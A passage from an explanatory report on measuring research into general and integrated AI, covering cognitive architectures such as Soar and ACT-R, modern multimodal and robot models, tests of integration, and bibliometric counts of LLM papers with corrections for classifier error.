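The stated aims that the GCRI surveys recorded are a poor guide to whether anyone works on integration, so it is better to look at the systems being built. A project can aim at general AI for years without building anything that sees, remembers and acts at the same time, while a company that wants to sell a warehouse robot may build such a system. Researchers have been building integrated systems since at least the early 1980s, at first mostly in small university groups and now also in the largest AI companies.

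### The complaint that isolated results don't add up

The best-known argument for integration began as a complaint about psychology. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, a talk published in 1973, Newell (1972) commented on a set of conference papers that he thought excellent, but worried that another thirty years of such papers would not produce a science of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and 24 either-or questions they were arguing about, such as whether people have one memory system or two. Psychologists seemed to hope that enough answers would eventually reveal how the mind works, but the questions never went away. One dispute, about how people report sounds played into both ears at once, had lasted 18 years and produced hundreds of papers.

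Newell blamed this partly on the lack of a "control structure", the part of a program that decides which operation comes next. People can do the same task by several methods, so a psychologist who has a model of memory but no model of control can always suggest another method that the subjects might have used. An experiment therefore rules out very little. He proposed three remedies: build models complete enough to perform the experimental task, study one complex task such as chess in full, or write a single program that does many different tasks, perhaps a whole intelligence test. Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) connects the third remedy with Soar, the cognitive architecture Newell worked on until his death in 1992.

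Newell said in the talk that AI, unlike psychology, had "the ingredients of accumulation", because new programs kept doing everything their predecessors did and more, so the talk should not be read as an attack on narrow AI.

By 2006 some senior AI researchers were objecting to the field's fragmentation. Brachman (2006), in *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, urged the field to reintegrate and return to its original mission. He argued that components that aren't intelligent in isolation can produce intelligent behaviour when they work together, so connecting them deserves as much attention as improving them. Sloman (2006), in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, blamed the fragmentation partly on failed predictions. He argued that when AI disappointed people, they blamed its tools and took up new ones, such as neural networks or simulated evolution, and each change created another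 faction that knew little about the others.

Nicholas Cassimatis proposed instead that a fairly small set of mechanisms, properly joined, could support all of human thought. He made the case in a 2006 special issue of AI Magazine, which he co-edited, on reaching human-level intelligence through integrated systems. As evidence he offered a program that worked out the grammar of sentences using only mechanisms from a model of how infants reason about physical objects. If he was right, a few shared mechanisms can do the work of hundreds of connected specialised programs; otherwise, integration is mostly a matter of engineering very large systems. Researchers still disagree about this, now with regard to neural networks.

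Researchers also gained places to publish such work. AAAI, an international association of AI researchers, ran a special track on "integrated intelligence" at its 2007 conference for systems that combine abilities such as planning, language and perception. The AGI conference series grew out of a 2006 workshop near Washington and held its first full meeting in Memphis in 2008. Its proceedings are a convenient source of designs for whole minds, such as Joscha Bach's MicroPsi. But the series attracts people who already like the term "AGI", and most of the recent robots and language-model systems described below first appeared elsewhere.

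### How Soar works

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes Soar as a set of fixed building blocks, with only the knowledge changing from task to task. Working memory holds the current situation, including sensor data, the agent's goals and its unfinished reasoning. Three long-term memories hold skills (as if-then rules), general facts and past experiences. Another module handles images and the layout of objects in space.

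Soar's manual uses the example of three blocks, A, B and C, that stand on a table. The program has to stack them with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. It does this by repeating a decision cycle:

1. Input: new information from the senses and the long-term memories enters working memory.
2. Elaboration: every rule whose "if" part matches working memory fires, all in parallel. One rule infers which blocks have nothing on top of them. Another proposes moves, and fires six times because each block could go onto either of the other two. Further rules can compare the proposals and record preferences, such as "B onto C is best".
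3. Selection: a fixed procedure uses the preferences to choose one move.
4. Application: rules for the chosen move carry it out, in this case by changing working memory so that B is on C. On a robot, they would write a command for the arm.
5. Output: any commands go to the motors, and the cycle starts again.

A Soar program reaches an impasse when it has no move to propose, no way to choose between moves, or no way to carry out the move it chose. Suppose the blocks program has no rules for comparing its six moves and no instruction to pick one at random. Soar then creates a smaller problem, called a substate, whose goal is to make the choice, and works on it with the same decision cycle. It might simulate each move. Putting A onto B first would be a mistake, because B has to go onto C before anything goes on top of it. Putting B onto C leaves only one more move, so Soar chooses that move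 and returns to the original problem.

Soar also learns from resolving an impasse. It traces which facts and rules led to the answer and combines them into a new rule, a process called chunking. In similar situations later, the new rule fires immediately and there is no impasse. Soar plans by running its ordinary cycle inside a substate and has no separate planning module.

Laird illustrates the integration with an exercise that James Boggs implemented in Soar. The instructions are to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when you last saw the sister of the person the new word names. The program parses the instructions with its language rules and rotates the word in its image module, where it recognises "MOM". It looks up its mother's sister among its facts, then searches its past experiences for their last meeting. The modules exchange information through working memory, and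 the rules select which one to use next. Newell said this control structure was missing from psychology.

ACT-R, the other long-running architecture, has parts similar to Soar's. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) explains that ACT-R's designers mainly want to model human behaviour, while Soar's want capable AI agents. ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of small slots, called buffers, so it must constantly store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them. It fires one rule at a time, while Soar combines many. ACT-R has to learn a new rule repeatedly before it replaces the old ones, but Soar can use a new rule at once. That makes Soar a less realistic model of people, and researchers who used it to model human learning closely had to slow its learning in the same way. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) adds that ACT-R learns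 how useful each rule tends to be, separately from whether the rule applies.

### What the architectures could do

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, looked beyond the dozen or so famous designs. They found 195 architectures in 17 surveys, online catalogues and other sources, and estimated that about 300 existed. They narrowed the list to the 84 that had a working implementation, several peer-reviewed papers and at least one practical application. Of these, 49 were active, meaning their developers had published a paper or updated their website or code within the previous year.

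Dozens of groups were working on integration in 2016, but few would count as general AI researchers by their stated aims. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that only a small number of projects, including Soar, ACT-R and NARS, explicitly pursued AGI. Others focused on one aspect of thought, such as attention or emotion, and a few were built for narrow tasks, such as inspecting surfaces for defects or composing music.

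Researchers had put most of their effort into memory, learning, reasoning and choosing actions. Almost half of the architectures had no vision, about a third could monitor their own thinking in some way, and only seven supported creative abilities. No architecture came close to covering even the review's restricted list of abilities.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also collected more than 900 projects that used these architectures. Over a third reproduced psychological experiments, in which a program succeeded if its answers, timing or mistakes resembled people's. Nearly a quarter involved robots, mostly finding their way around or handling objects. Others involved games, military simulations and language processing. The psychological tests usually covered one small aspect of an ability, and different groups rarely reproduced the same experiment. The main exception was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle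 about moving a stack of discs between rods.

Most of these architectures could not carry knowledge from one task to the next. Researchers typically built a separate model for each new task, with its own settings or knowledge base. An architecture might therefore be credited with vision, language and planning even though no single program built with it used all three. Newell had wanted one program that could do many tasks, but the field he inspired had mostly produced frameworks for building separate programs. One exception was the Semantic Pointer Architecture, which could perform eight unrelated tasks without being reset.

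### How people build integrated systems now

Kotseruba and Tsotsos left out deep learning because its models did not yet form a unified framework, though they expected it to play some part in future architectures. Most of the integrated systems people now use depend on deep learning.

One approach is to train a single network on several kinds of data. In 2022 Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind described Gato, which could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm, using the same learned weights. They converted words, patches of images, button presses and joint movements into one long sequence of numbers and trained the network to predict what came next. Gato learned 604 tasks but was mediocre at many of them.

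Another approach puts an LLM inside a larger program, which gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model rereads the whole text before choosing its next step. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, the program may also save notes in files or a database and retrieve them later. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes such systems in terms borrowed from Soar. The text the model is reading serves as its working memory, and the saved notes as its memory for facts and experiences.

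The control structure strongly affects how well these systems perform. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of number puzzles when it reasoned in a single line of steps, and 74% when a surrounding program had it explore several lines, evaluate them and go back from dead ends. Newer models learn to do some of this searching themselves, so the gain would probably be smaller today.

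A few researchers combine the old and new designs. *CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system in which Soar queries an LLM when it reaches an impasse, then uses chunking to turn the answer into a permanent rule. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), an LLM translates ordinary language into rules for Soar. Both use Soar's explicit signal that it can't determine its next step. Most LLM agents lack such a signal, and an LLM will usually produce a next step whether or not it is a good one.

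Robots provide the clearest cases, because a robot that tidies a room has to understand the request, find the objects and move them. Soar's developers had tried this on a small scale. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025), first published in a journal in 2012, describes a Soar agent that learned words from a human teacher by connecting them with what it saw and did. In 2023 Google DeepMind created RT-2 by training a model that had already learned from images and text to write robot movements as though they were another language.

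Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, went further in April 2025 with its model π0.5. Given an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", the model takes in images from the robot's cameras, generates a smaller step such as "pick up the plate", and then produces about a second of movement before processing new images. The company tested it in homes that were not in the training data. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from later in 2025, combines a model that plans and can search the web with another that moves the robot. In a demonstration, the system looked up local recycling rules and sorted rubbish accordingly.

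### Integrated or only assembled?

People who agree about how these systems work can still disagree about whether they are integrated. Qureshi and colleagues argue that predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) cannot by itself produce general intelligence, however large the model, because it leaves out lasting memory, an understanding of cause and effect, and contact with the physical world. They recommend combining specialised modules instead. But their description of LLMs as unable to perceive or act fits only text-only models, not recent robot systems such as RT-2, which controls an arm by predicting tokens. A critic could also call their proposal "assembled" rather than integrated, because it is a collection of modules passing messages to one another.

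The number of networks in a system is a poor measure of how integrated it is. π0.5 looks like a single model, but it was built from an image network and a language model that other people had trained separately and joined, with extra weights then added for movement. Human brains also have specialised regions. How much information passes between the parts, and whether it goes in both directions, seems to matter more.

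ChatGPT's voice mode, for example, used three models in a row before 2024. The first turned speech into text, the second wrote a reply and the third read it aloud. The second model never received the user's tone of voice or any background noise, so it couldn't respond to them. OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced the three models with one network trained on text, images and sound, which had access to that information when it composed the reply.

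Cognitive architectures also often do badly by this standard. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that most of them largely left out how perception and higher-level thinking affect each other, and that researchers who did combine several senses usually tailored the combination to one application. LLM agents have a similar weakness, because their notes influence the model only as text and the model's weights normally stay the same however much experience the agent records. In Soar, by contrast, a learned rule becomes part of how the system makes decisions.

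### Tests of integration

The simplest test of a system that combines several abilities is to remove one component and see what fails. Guanzhi Wang and colleagues did this in 2023 with Voyager, an agent that used GPT-4 to play the building game Minecraft and saved the skills it learned as small programs. When they chose its goals at random, it discovered 93% fewer kinds of item. When it could not check its own work, it discovered 73% fewer. Without its library of saved skills, it started well but later stopped making progress.

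These results show that Voyager needed each part, but any chain of separate programs would also fail if one were removed. Removing a component is more informative when it damages an ability that the component was not supposed to provide.

A second test is whether learning one ability improves another. When Physical Intelligence trained a version of π0.5 without images and text from the web, the robot became noticeably worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object, even though the web data contained no robot movements. Knowledge from pictures and captions had evidently reached the part of the model that moved the arm. Results for Gato were more mixed. Reed and colleagues held back four tasks to see whether earlier training would help the network learn them, and it did not help with one of them, an Atari boxing game.

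A gain can come simply from more training data, so a careful experimenter would compare it with the gain from an equal amount of extra data on the original task. A failure to transfer doesn't prove that two abilities can't work together. A driver uses eyesight and steering together, although practice at steering doesn't sharpen eyesight.

A variant of this test presents the same problem in two forms. IsoBench, published by Deqing Fu and colleagues in 2024, gives models problems in mathematics, science, algorithms and chess as either text or images. Claude 3 Opus scored 28.7 percentage points lower with images than with text, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 18.7 points lower. Both models could interpret images and reason, but they reasoned much less well about problems shown as images. The gap may have narrowed in newer models, but the method still works.

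The third test is a task that needs several abilities at once. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe one that researchers gave to a robot running Polyscheme, Cassimatis's architecture. A person and the robot are in a room with two traffic cones, and the person tells the robot to go to "the cone". An obstacle hides one of the cones from the person but not from the robot. To choose correctly, the robot has to understand the command, see the room, and work out what the person can see.

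A joint task is most useful when researchers also measure each ability separately. Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time on tests of each of four abilities. If the abilities operated in a chain and their errors were independent, the system would succeed about 66% of the time (0.9⁴) on a task requiring all four. A result of 50% would suggest that information gets lost between the parts, while 80% would suggest that the parts correct one another's errors, as when knowing what people usually ask for helps a listener make out a mumbled word. The comparison is fair only if the separate tests are as hard as the corresponding parts of the joint task.

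Researchers have also proposed batteries of tests, such as a "Cognitive Decathlon", but Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that most of this work had remained theoretical. A decathlon with separate events would also measure breadth more than integration. A system that passed each event to a different program could win it, but would probably fail a task that requires combining several abilities.

### Why examples don't give a share

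Many working systems now combine several abilities, which shows that some researchers work on integration but not how much of AI research their work represents. Like the GCRI surveys, Kotseruba and Tsotsos's review has no denominator, and its total depends on where they searched and what they included. They also warned that their charts record only whether an architecture has an ability, not how good that ability is or whether someone added it for a single demonstration.

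The choice of threshold matters even more for current systems. If an LLM with a search tool counts as integrated, so do most commercial AI assistants and much of the research on LLM agents. If integration requires evidence that learning in one ability improves another, the list might shrink to some multimodal and robot models whose developers have tested for this. Many other systems might also qualify, but nobody has published such tests of them.

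## Counting papers by subject

Conferences and databases list all the papers they contain, so anyone can sort the papers by subject and work out what percentage concern LLMs, robots or tumours. This is a branch of bibliometrics, the measurement of research through its publications, keywords and citations. The surveys of AGI projects and the review of cognitive architectures counted examples but had no total to compare them with.

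### How a count works

A count starts with a corpus, the collection of papers that will serve as the total. AI researchers publish much of their best-known work at conferences, so many counts use a few leading ones: ACL for language, CVPR for computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning in general. The alternative is to use a large database and decide which of its papers are about AI. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, relied on tags in OpenAlex, a free database of more than 245 million research outputs. A paper on computer vision or speech recognition counted as AI only if it also had the tag "AI" or "machine learning". Hung cites Liu and colleagues (2021), who found that different search strategies produced collections of AI papers that differed substantially in size and content. *Measurement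 in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) lists "What is AI?" as the first problem in its report on a 2019 Stanford workshop, where more than 150 specialists discussed how to measure AI.

Labelling the papers is harder. The simplest method, searching for keywords, is quick and easy to repeat, but its results depend on the authors' wording. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists "Large Language Models" 1,053 times among authors' keywords, "LLM" 726 times, "Large Language Model" 459 times, "large language models" 382 times and "LLMs" 329 times. Searching only for the most common spelling would miss almost two-thirds of these entries. Adding up the five numbers could count some papers more than once, because an author can list more than one spelling.

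A topic model groups papers with similar wording, without needing a list of terms, and a person or an LLM then names each group. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorted its papers into 50 groups this way and used Google's Gemini to name them. The method can reveal subjects that nobody thought to search for, but it is a poor way to look for a particular one. Papers that aim at general AI may share no distinctive wording, so they might never form a group.

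Some conferences ask authors to classify their own papers. ICLR, for example, has them choose one primary area from a list. Authors know what their papers are about, but many papers fit several areas. A benchmark for LLMs could go under "foundation or frontier models, including LLMs" or under "datasets and benchmarks".

Recent counts often use an LLM to classify each paper by applying written criteria to its title and abstract. This can identify relevant papers that contain none of the expected keywords. Because the LLM also makes mistakes, careful researchers have people label a sample by hand and compare those labels with the LLM's. They then divide the number of papers on the subject by the total number in the corpus to get the subject's share.

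People are imperfect judges too. For *LLLMs*, a survey of research on the limitations of LLMs, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) had four people, two of them professors in the field, rate how far abstracts discussed those limitations. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the raters' agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.57 after they discussed their disagreements and rewrote the guidelines. A version of the measure that penalises near misses less rose from 0.62 to 0.75. Deciding whether an abstract "aims at general AI" would probably be at least as hard.

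### Why one count gives 10% and another 75%

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed 80,814 papers that ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted between 2017 and 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban used software to choose keywords, the phrases closest in meaning to each paper as a whole, and merged some variants. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, about 19% of that year's 19,800 papers.

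Their figures for ACL look surprisingly low. The label "large language models" covers only 447 of ACL's 4,547 papers in 2025, or about 10%. Kostikova and colleagues, who also studied the main conferences for language research at about the same time, classed over 75% of papers in what they call their ACL dataset as LLM-related by late 2024.

Most of the gap comes from the labelling rules. Khanbayov and Kurban's 447 papers have the plural label "large language models". Their ranking lists the singular "large language model" separately, and higher. Across all five conferences in 2025, about 1,296 papers have the plural label, while 3,720 have some keyword containing "language model". If the ratio between these two counts were the same at ACL, counting every paper with such a keyword would give about 28%.

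The rest of the gap arises because Khanbayov and Kurban labeled papers by their main subjects, while Kostikova and colleagues also counted papers that mentioned LLMs only in passing. Kostikova and colleagues first kept every paper whose title or abstract contained at least one of 90 terms, including "prompt engineering" and the names of several training methods. An LLM then rated the abstracts from 0 to 5, and every paper above 0 counted as LLM-related. A paper on translating Swahili that used GPT-4 for comparison would count under this rule, but Khanbayov and Kurban might label it only "neural machine translation".

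The two counts also cover different dates and conferences, but these differences mostly make the gap harder to explain. Khanbayov and Kurban's figure is for the later year, so it should be higher. Kostikova and colleagues' "ACL" group includes several other language conferences and ICLR. Including ICLR should lower their share, because only 30% of its 2024 papers passed their keyword filter, compared with 77% at ACL itself.

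Counting only late 2024 raises the figure somewhat. For 2024 as a whole, 62% of the papers in the group passed the keyword filter, so at most 62% were LLM-related. The 75% figure probably reflects EMNLP, a language conference held that November, where 81% of the papers passed.

The two studies also differ in how many ACL papers they count. Kostikova and colleagues collected 1,916 papers from the 2024 conference, while Khanbayov and Kurban collected 2,755, even though they say they left out workshop papers and the secondary "Findings" volumes. An error in their total would change their 10% figure, but not nearly enough to raise it to 75%.

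Labelling rules affect trends as well as counts. At ACL, the number of papers with the plural label grew from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. But "pre-trained language models" had been a popular topic there, peaking in 2021, and Khanbayov and Kurban think the newer term absorbed it, so some of the rise came from researchers renaming their work. Xia and colleagues, who used an LLM to judge relevance, found steadier growth across 77 computer science conferences, from 503 LLM papers in 2019 to 2,027 in 2022 and 7,109 in 2024.

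Xia and colleagues counted 16,193 LLM papers, just under 10% of the 168,331 papers those conferences published over six years. The share varied widely by field and year. By 2024, LLMs were the subject of more than 60% of papers at language conferences, around 20% at general machine-learning conferences, about 10% in computer vision and computer systems, and a very small share at theory conferences. The researchers labeled papers with a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and do not report checking its labels by hand, so these percentages are less certain than the size of the corpus might suggest.

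The newest figures are for ICLR 2026. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) found signs that 2,260 of 5,410 posters, or 41.8%, were about LLMs or other foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks). The blog doesn't give its labelling rule, and its total is slightly higher than the 5,355 papers that ICLR says it accepted. The share is much lower when authors classify their own papers. In ICLR's public records for 2025 and 2026 together, about one accepted paper in seven has "foundation or frontier models, including LLMs" as its primary area. Many of the other LLM papers are presumably under headings such as safety, benchmarks or reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

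NeurIPS has no primary area for LLMs. Its call for papers lists them under "deep learning", which also includes much other work on neural networks and made up about a third of its papers in 2025. The best available figure for the share of NeurIPS papers on LLMs is therefore Xia and colleagues' estimate of around 20% for 2024.

| Count | Corpus | Rule for an LLM paper | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanbayov and Kurban | ACL, 2025 | Has the label "large language models" | 10% |
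| Khanbayov and Kurban | Five conferences, 2025 | Has a keyword containing "language model" | 19% |
| Xia and colleagues | 77 conferences, 2019–2024 | An LLM judges it relevant | 10% |
| Kostikova and colleagues | Language conferences and ICLR, late 2024 | Mentions LLMs in the title or abstract | Over 75% |
| Kostikova and colleagues | Preprints in four areas of AI, late 2024 | Mentions LLMs in the title or abstract | Just over 30% |
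| PIRA Blog | ICLR posters, 2026 | Not stated | 42% |

These counts suggest that LLMs are the subject of between a fifth and two-fifths of recent papers at general machine-learning conferences, and of most papers at language conferences. Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, show the same pattern. By early 2025, about 80% of those filed under language mentioned LLMs, compared with under 20% of those filed under computer vision or machine learning.

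### When researchers change conferences

The quickest way to label a paper is by where it appeared. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 106,622 papers from 13 conferences into five subfields using CSRankings, a website that assigns each conference to one area of computer science. Every ACL paper counts as language research and every ICLR paper as machine learning. This method requires no judgement about individual papers, but it works only if researchers keep sending the same kind of work to the same conferences.

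A paper's venue doesn't reliably show its subject. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) used an LLM to find the papers on natural language processing (NLP), or computing research on language, among 141,710 papers from 23 conferences and journals. The LLM was given only titles and abstracts, so the venue's name couldn't affect the result. About 26% of the 63,132 language papers it identified had appeared at general machine learning or AI conferences, and labelling by venue would have put all of those in the wrong subfield. They include some of the most important work on LLMs, such as the papers on GPT-3 and chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning), which appeared at NeurIPS, and on LoRA (a way of adapting large models with relatively little computation), which appeared at ICLR.

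Jurgens then followed 4,181 established language researchers. Until 2020 they published about 76 to 80% of their papers at language venues, but by 2025 the share had fallen to 63%. From 2015 to 2025, the share they published at general machine-learning venues rose from about 4% to 31%.

Averages over time show a smaller change. Between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026, the typical researcher's share of papers at the main language conferences fell by 19.2 percentage points, while the share at general machine-learning venues rose by 8.6 points. But 14.8 points of the fall went to the Findings volumes, which began in 2020 for papers that just miss the main programme. A corpus without Findings, such as Khanbayov and Kurban's, therefore leaves out a growing part of what language researchers publish.

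New researchers are also shifting from language venues to general machine-learning venues. Jurgens looked at each new researcher's first three papers as lead author. The share who published most of these at language venues fell from 84% in 2019 to 74% in 2024, while the share who published mostly at general machine-learning venues rose from 5% to 21%.

Anyone counting papers by subject needs to know whether these researchers changed their subject or only their conference. Jurgens separated the two and attributes 58% of the gain at machine-learning venues to researchers sending work on the same topics to different places. That estimate uses a coarse list of topics, with about 74% of the papers under one heading, "Artificial Intelligence", so it would miss many real changes of subject. When Jurgens used 50 finer groups, the topics of researchers who had moved had changed noticeably more than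 those of researchers who had stayed. The shift probably includes both changes of subject and changes of conference alone.

Researchers may choose machine-learning venues over language venues partly to get more citations. Papers at machine-learning venues received roughly 75 to 118% more citations than similar papers at language venues, depending on the comparison. The 118% figure comes from comparing papers by the same author, so famous researchers' preference for NeurIPS doesn't fully explain the gap. But Jurgens doesn't claim that the venue causes the extra citations, and the papers may differ in ways that the matching missed.

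### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier's false positives and false negatives don't usually cancel out. When a subject is rare, even a good classifier can flag more papers incorrectly than correctly, because there are so many more papers on other subjects.

Suppose a classifier flags 12% of a corpus as research on general AI. The true share is what we would get if people labelled every paper correctly. To estimate it from the flagged share of 12%, we need the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the proportion of general-AI papers that it flags, and specificity is the proportion of other papers that it does not flag. We can estimate both from a sample labelled by hand.

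The flagged papers are a mixture of correct and mistaken flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. If the measured share is 0.12, the sensitivity is 0.80 and the specificity is 0.92, the true share is (0.12 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.92 − 1), which is 0.04 / 0.72, or about 5.6%.

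The estimated share of papers about general AI is less than half the share the classifier flags. In a set of 1,000 papers, for example, about 56 are really about general AI. The classifier flags 80% of those, or about 44, and also flags 8% of the other 944, or about 76. Nearly two-thirds of the 120 flagged papers are therefore mistakes.

The corrected figure is very sensitive to the specificity. If the specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.92, the true share would be 8.1%, and if it were 0.90, the true share would be 2.9%. A small hand check is too imprecise to distinguish these values. Suppose people label 200 papers as not about general AI, and the classifier has flagged 16 of them. The usual 95% margin of error then gives a specificity between about 0.88 and 0.96, which puts the true share between almost zero and about 10%. Measuring a rare kind of research therefore requires hand-labeling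 many papers that have nothing to do with it.

The classifier labelled 17.0% of papers at general machine-learning venues as language research, and Jurgens reports the precision and recall needed to correct this figure. Precision at those venues (the proportion of flagged papers that really belong) was 0.79, so about 13.4% of all papers were correctly flagged. Recall, or sensitivity, was 0.92, meaning that the correctly flagged papers were 92% of all the real language papers, so the true share was about 14.6%. The wrongly flagged papers were mostly about general techniques, such as compressing a network, and used an LLM only as the test case.

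The classifier did better on papers from language venues, where its precision was 0.94 and its recall 0.98. Its error rates therefore depend on the kind of paper, and a correction estimated from ACL papers would be wrong for ICLR. The error rates may also change as vocabulary changes, which could make a subject appear to grow or shrink.

A hand check also has to cover every stage of the labelling. Kostikova and colleagues checked 445 papers by hand. Their chosen model missed 21 of the 383 that mentioned LLMs, a sensitivity of about 0.95. But all 445 papers had already passed the keyword filter, so the check can't show how many of the more than 180,000 papers the filter discarded mentioned LLMs in terms it didn't include.

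### LLM papers and general AI

Even a perfect count of LLM papers would be only a rough measure of research on general AI. It comes closest to the object criterion, which classifies papers by the system they study, but it would include some papers on narrow systems. Xia and colleagues count Google's BERT, from 2018, as an LLM, which is why they could find 503 LLM papers from 2019. Researchers usually retrained BERT separately for each task, so a paper that turned it into a spam filter would be counted even though the resulting system was narrow. The count could also miss a paper on a general-purpose robot model if its abstract mentions only cameras and arms.

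Many LLM papers clearly don't meet the aim criterion. For example, a 2023 paper in Kostikova and colleagues' collection tested OpenAI's GPT-4V on medical images. The model could recognise the type of scan and the part of the body, but it had trouble diagnosing diseases. The system was general-purpose, but the researchers wanted to know whether it was useful in medicine. More than 30% of LLM papers in early 2025 discussed the models' limitations in some depth, and the researchers who wrote them may not have been trying to build anything more general.

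The LLM posters at ICLR 2026 had similarly practical subjects. PIRA Blog found signs of work on efficiency in 47% of them and on evaluation in 44.5%, with many posters in both groups. Such work may well contribute to general AI, but it's impossible to tell from a subject label which papers will do so and which will only reduce electricity costs.

Keyword searches can just as easily undercount work on general AI, because that work often doesn't mention it. For example, a search for "AGI" in titles and abstracts would miss DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, whose title and abstract discuss only model size, data and computing budgets. DeepMind's declared aim was AGI, and the paper changed how companies built LLMs by showing that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

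Older work can be missing from both kinds of count. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba presented Adam, a method of adjusting a network's weights during training, at ICLR in 2015. Developers later used versions of it to train most of the well-known LLMs, but a count by subject would correctly put the paper under optimisation.

None of these studies counts papers that name AGI. The term isn't among Khanbayov and Kurban's top 20 topics, but that list ranks topics by growth as well as size and doesn't show how many papers used the term. Searching a general database for "AGI" would also return papers on tax and chemistry, because AGI stands for adjusted gross income and AgI is the chemical formula for silver iodide. The search could also return papers that mention AGI briefly in the introduction but study a narrow problem, such as traffic forecasting.

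The ambiguity of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the term in the Politburo's 2023 statement, also complicates searches of Chinese research. This could affect a large part of the total, since mainland China's share of the world's AI papers rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025 in Hung's data. In 2022 William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University identified 30 Chinese institutions that were working on some aspect of general AI. They included machine learning and brain–computer interfaces among the relevant aspects, a definition so broad that it would include most of the world's large AI departments.

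Counts of research on integrated systems vary even more than counts of LLM papers. The nearest common label is "agent", which usually means a program that takes actions as well as producing text. Khanbayov and Kurban found a little over 150 papers in 2025 under four overlapping agent keywords, less than 1% of their corpus. PIRA Blog found signs of work on agents or their security in 28.3% of ICLR posters a year later. The subject is growing quickly, but not fast enough to explain a thirtyfold difference in one year. The word also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, where any program that learns by trial and error is an agent, including one that only learns to navigate a grid.

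Khanbayov and Kurban expect the topics that surge between 2026 and 2028 to include LLM agents and world models, which predict how an agent's actions will change its surroundings. They base this on a test for fast-growing new topics that appear at several conferences. When they applied the test to data from 2022, it picked out 71 topics, and 19 at least tripled by 2025. That is twice the rate for topics in general, but nearly three-quarters of the picks were wrong.

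### Research that companies don't publish

Counting papers misses unpublished research, and some of the organisations doing the most work on general-purpose models have become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail at NeurIPS in 2020, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, training data and computing requirements, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI.

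Rankings of who does LLM research may be affected by how much of their work companies publish. In Xia and colleagues' data, Google ranked first or second in number of LLM papers every year from 2019 to 2023. By 2024 the leaders were universities, including Tsinghua and Zhejiang in China and Nanyang in Singapore. Xia and colleagues suggest that freely available models and work with companies had helped universities do more of this research. That is plausible, but the ranking would look much the same if companies were doing as much research as before and publishing less of it.

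Gaps in databases make company research even harder to track. Hung notes that OpenAlex is less likely to include research from company laboratories, and that it lists authors' institutions for only about 51% of its AI papers. Researchers can't use OpenAlex to tell whether the rest came from companies or universities.

We can calculate how much unpublished research could change the share. Suppose 200 of 1,000 published papers are about general-purpose models, a share of 20%, and companies do enough unpublished research to fill another 250 papers. If none of that research is about general-purpose models, the true share is 200 out of 1,250, or 16%. If all of it is, the true share is 450 out of 1,250, or 36%. The range widens as the amount of unpublished research increases, and a bigger sample of published papers doesn't narrow it.

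Unpublished research could put the true figure for the whole field above or below the published share, so it isn't necessarily near the top of that range. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work mainly on general-purpose models, and their unpublished work very probably makes the published share too low for those laboratories. But companies also keep a great deal of narrow research to themselves. Banks don't publish their best methods of detecting fraud, and advertising companies have little reason to explain how they predict clicks. The published share could be too high for the field as a whole if enough of this narrow work goes unpublished.

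## Measuring breadth instead of subject

Counting papers by subject can't distinguish a spam filter built on BERT from a model that writes code and answers legal questions, because both belong under language models. Measuring breadth might separate them. But breadth in AI research can mean how many ideas the field explores, how many industries use the results, or how many abilities a system has. One can rise while another falls, so a measurement of one is poor evidence about the others.

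### Breadth of ideas

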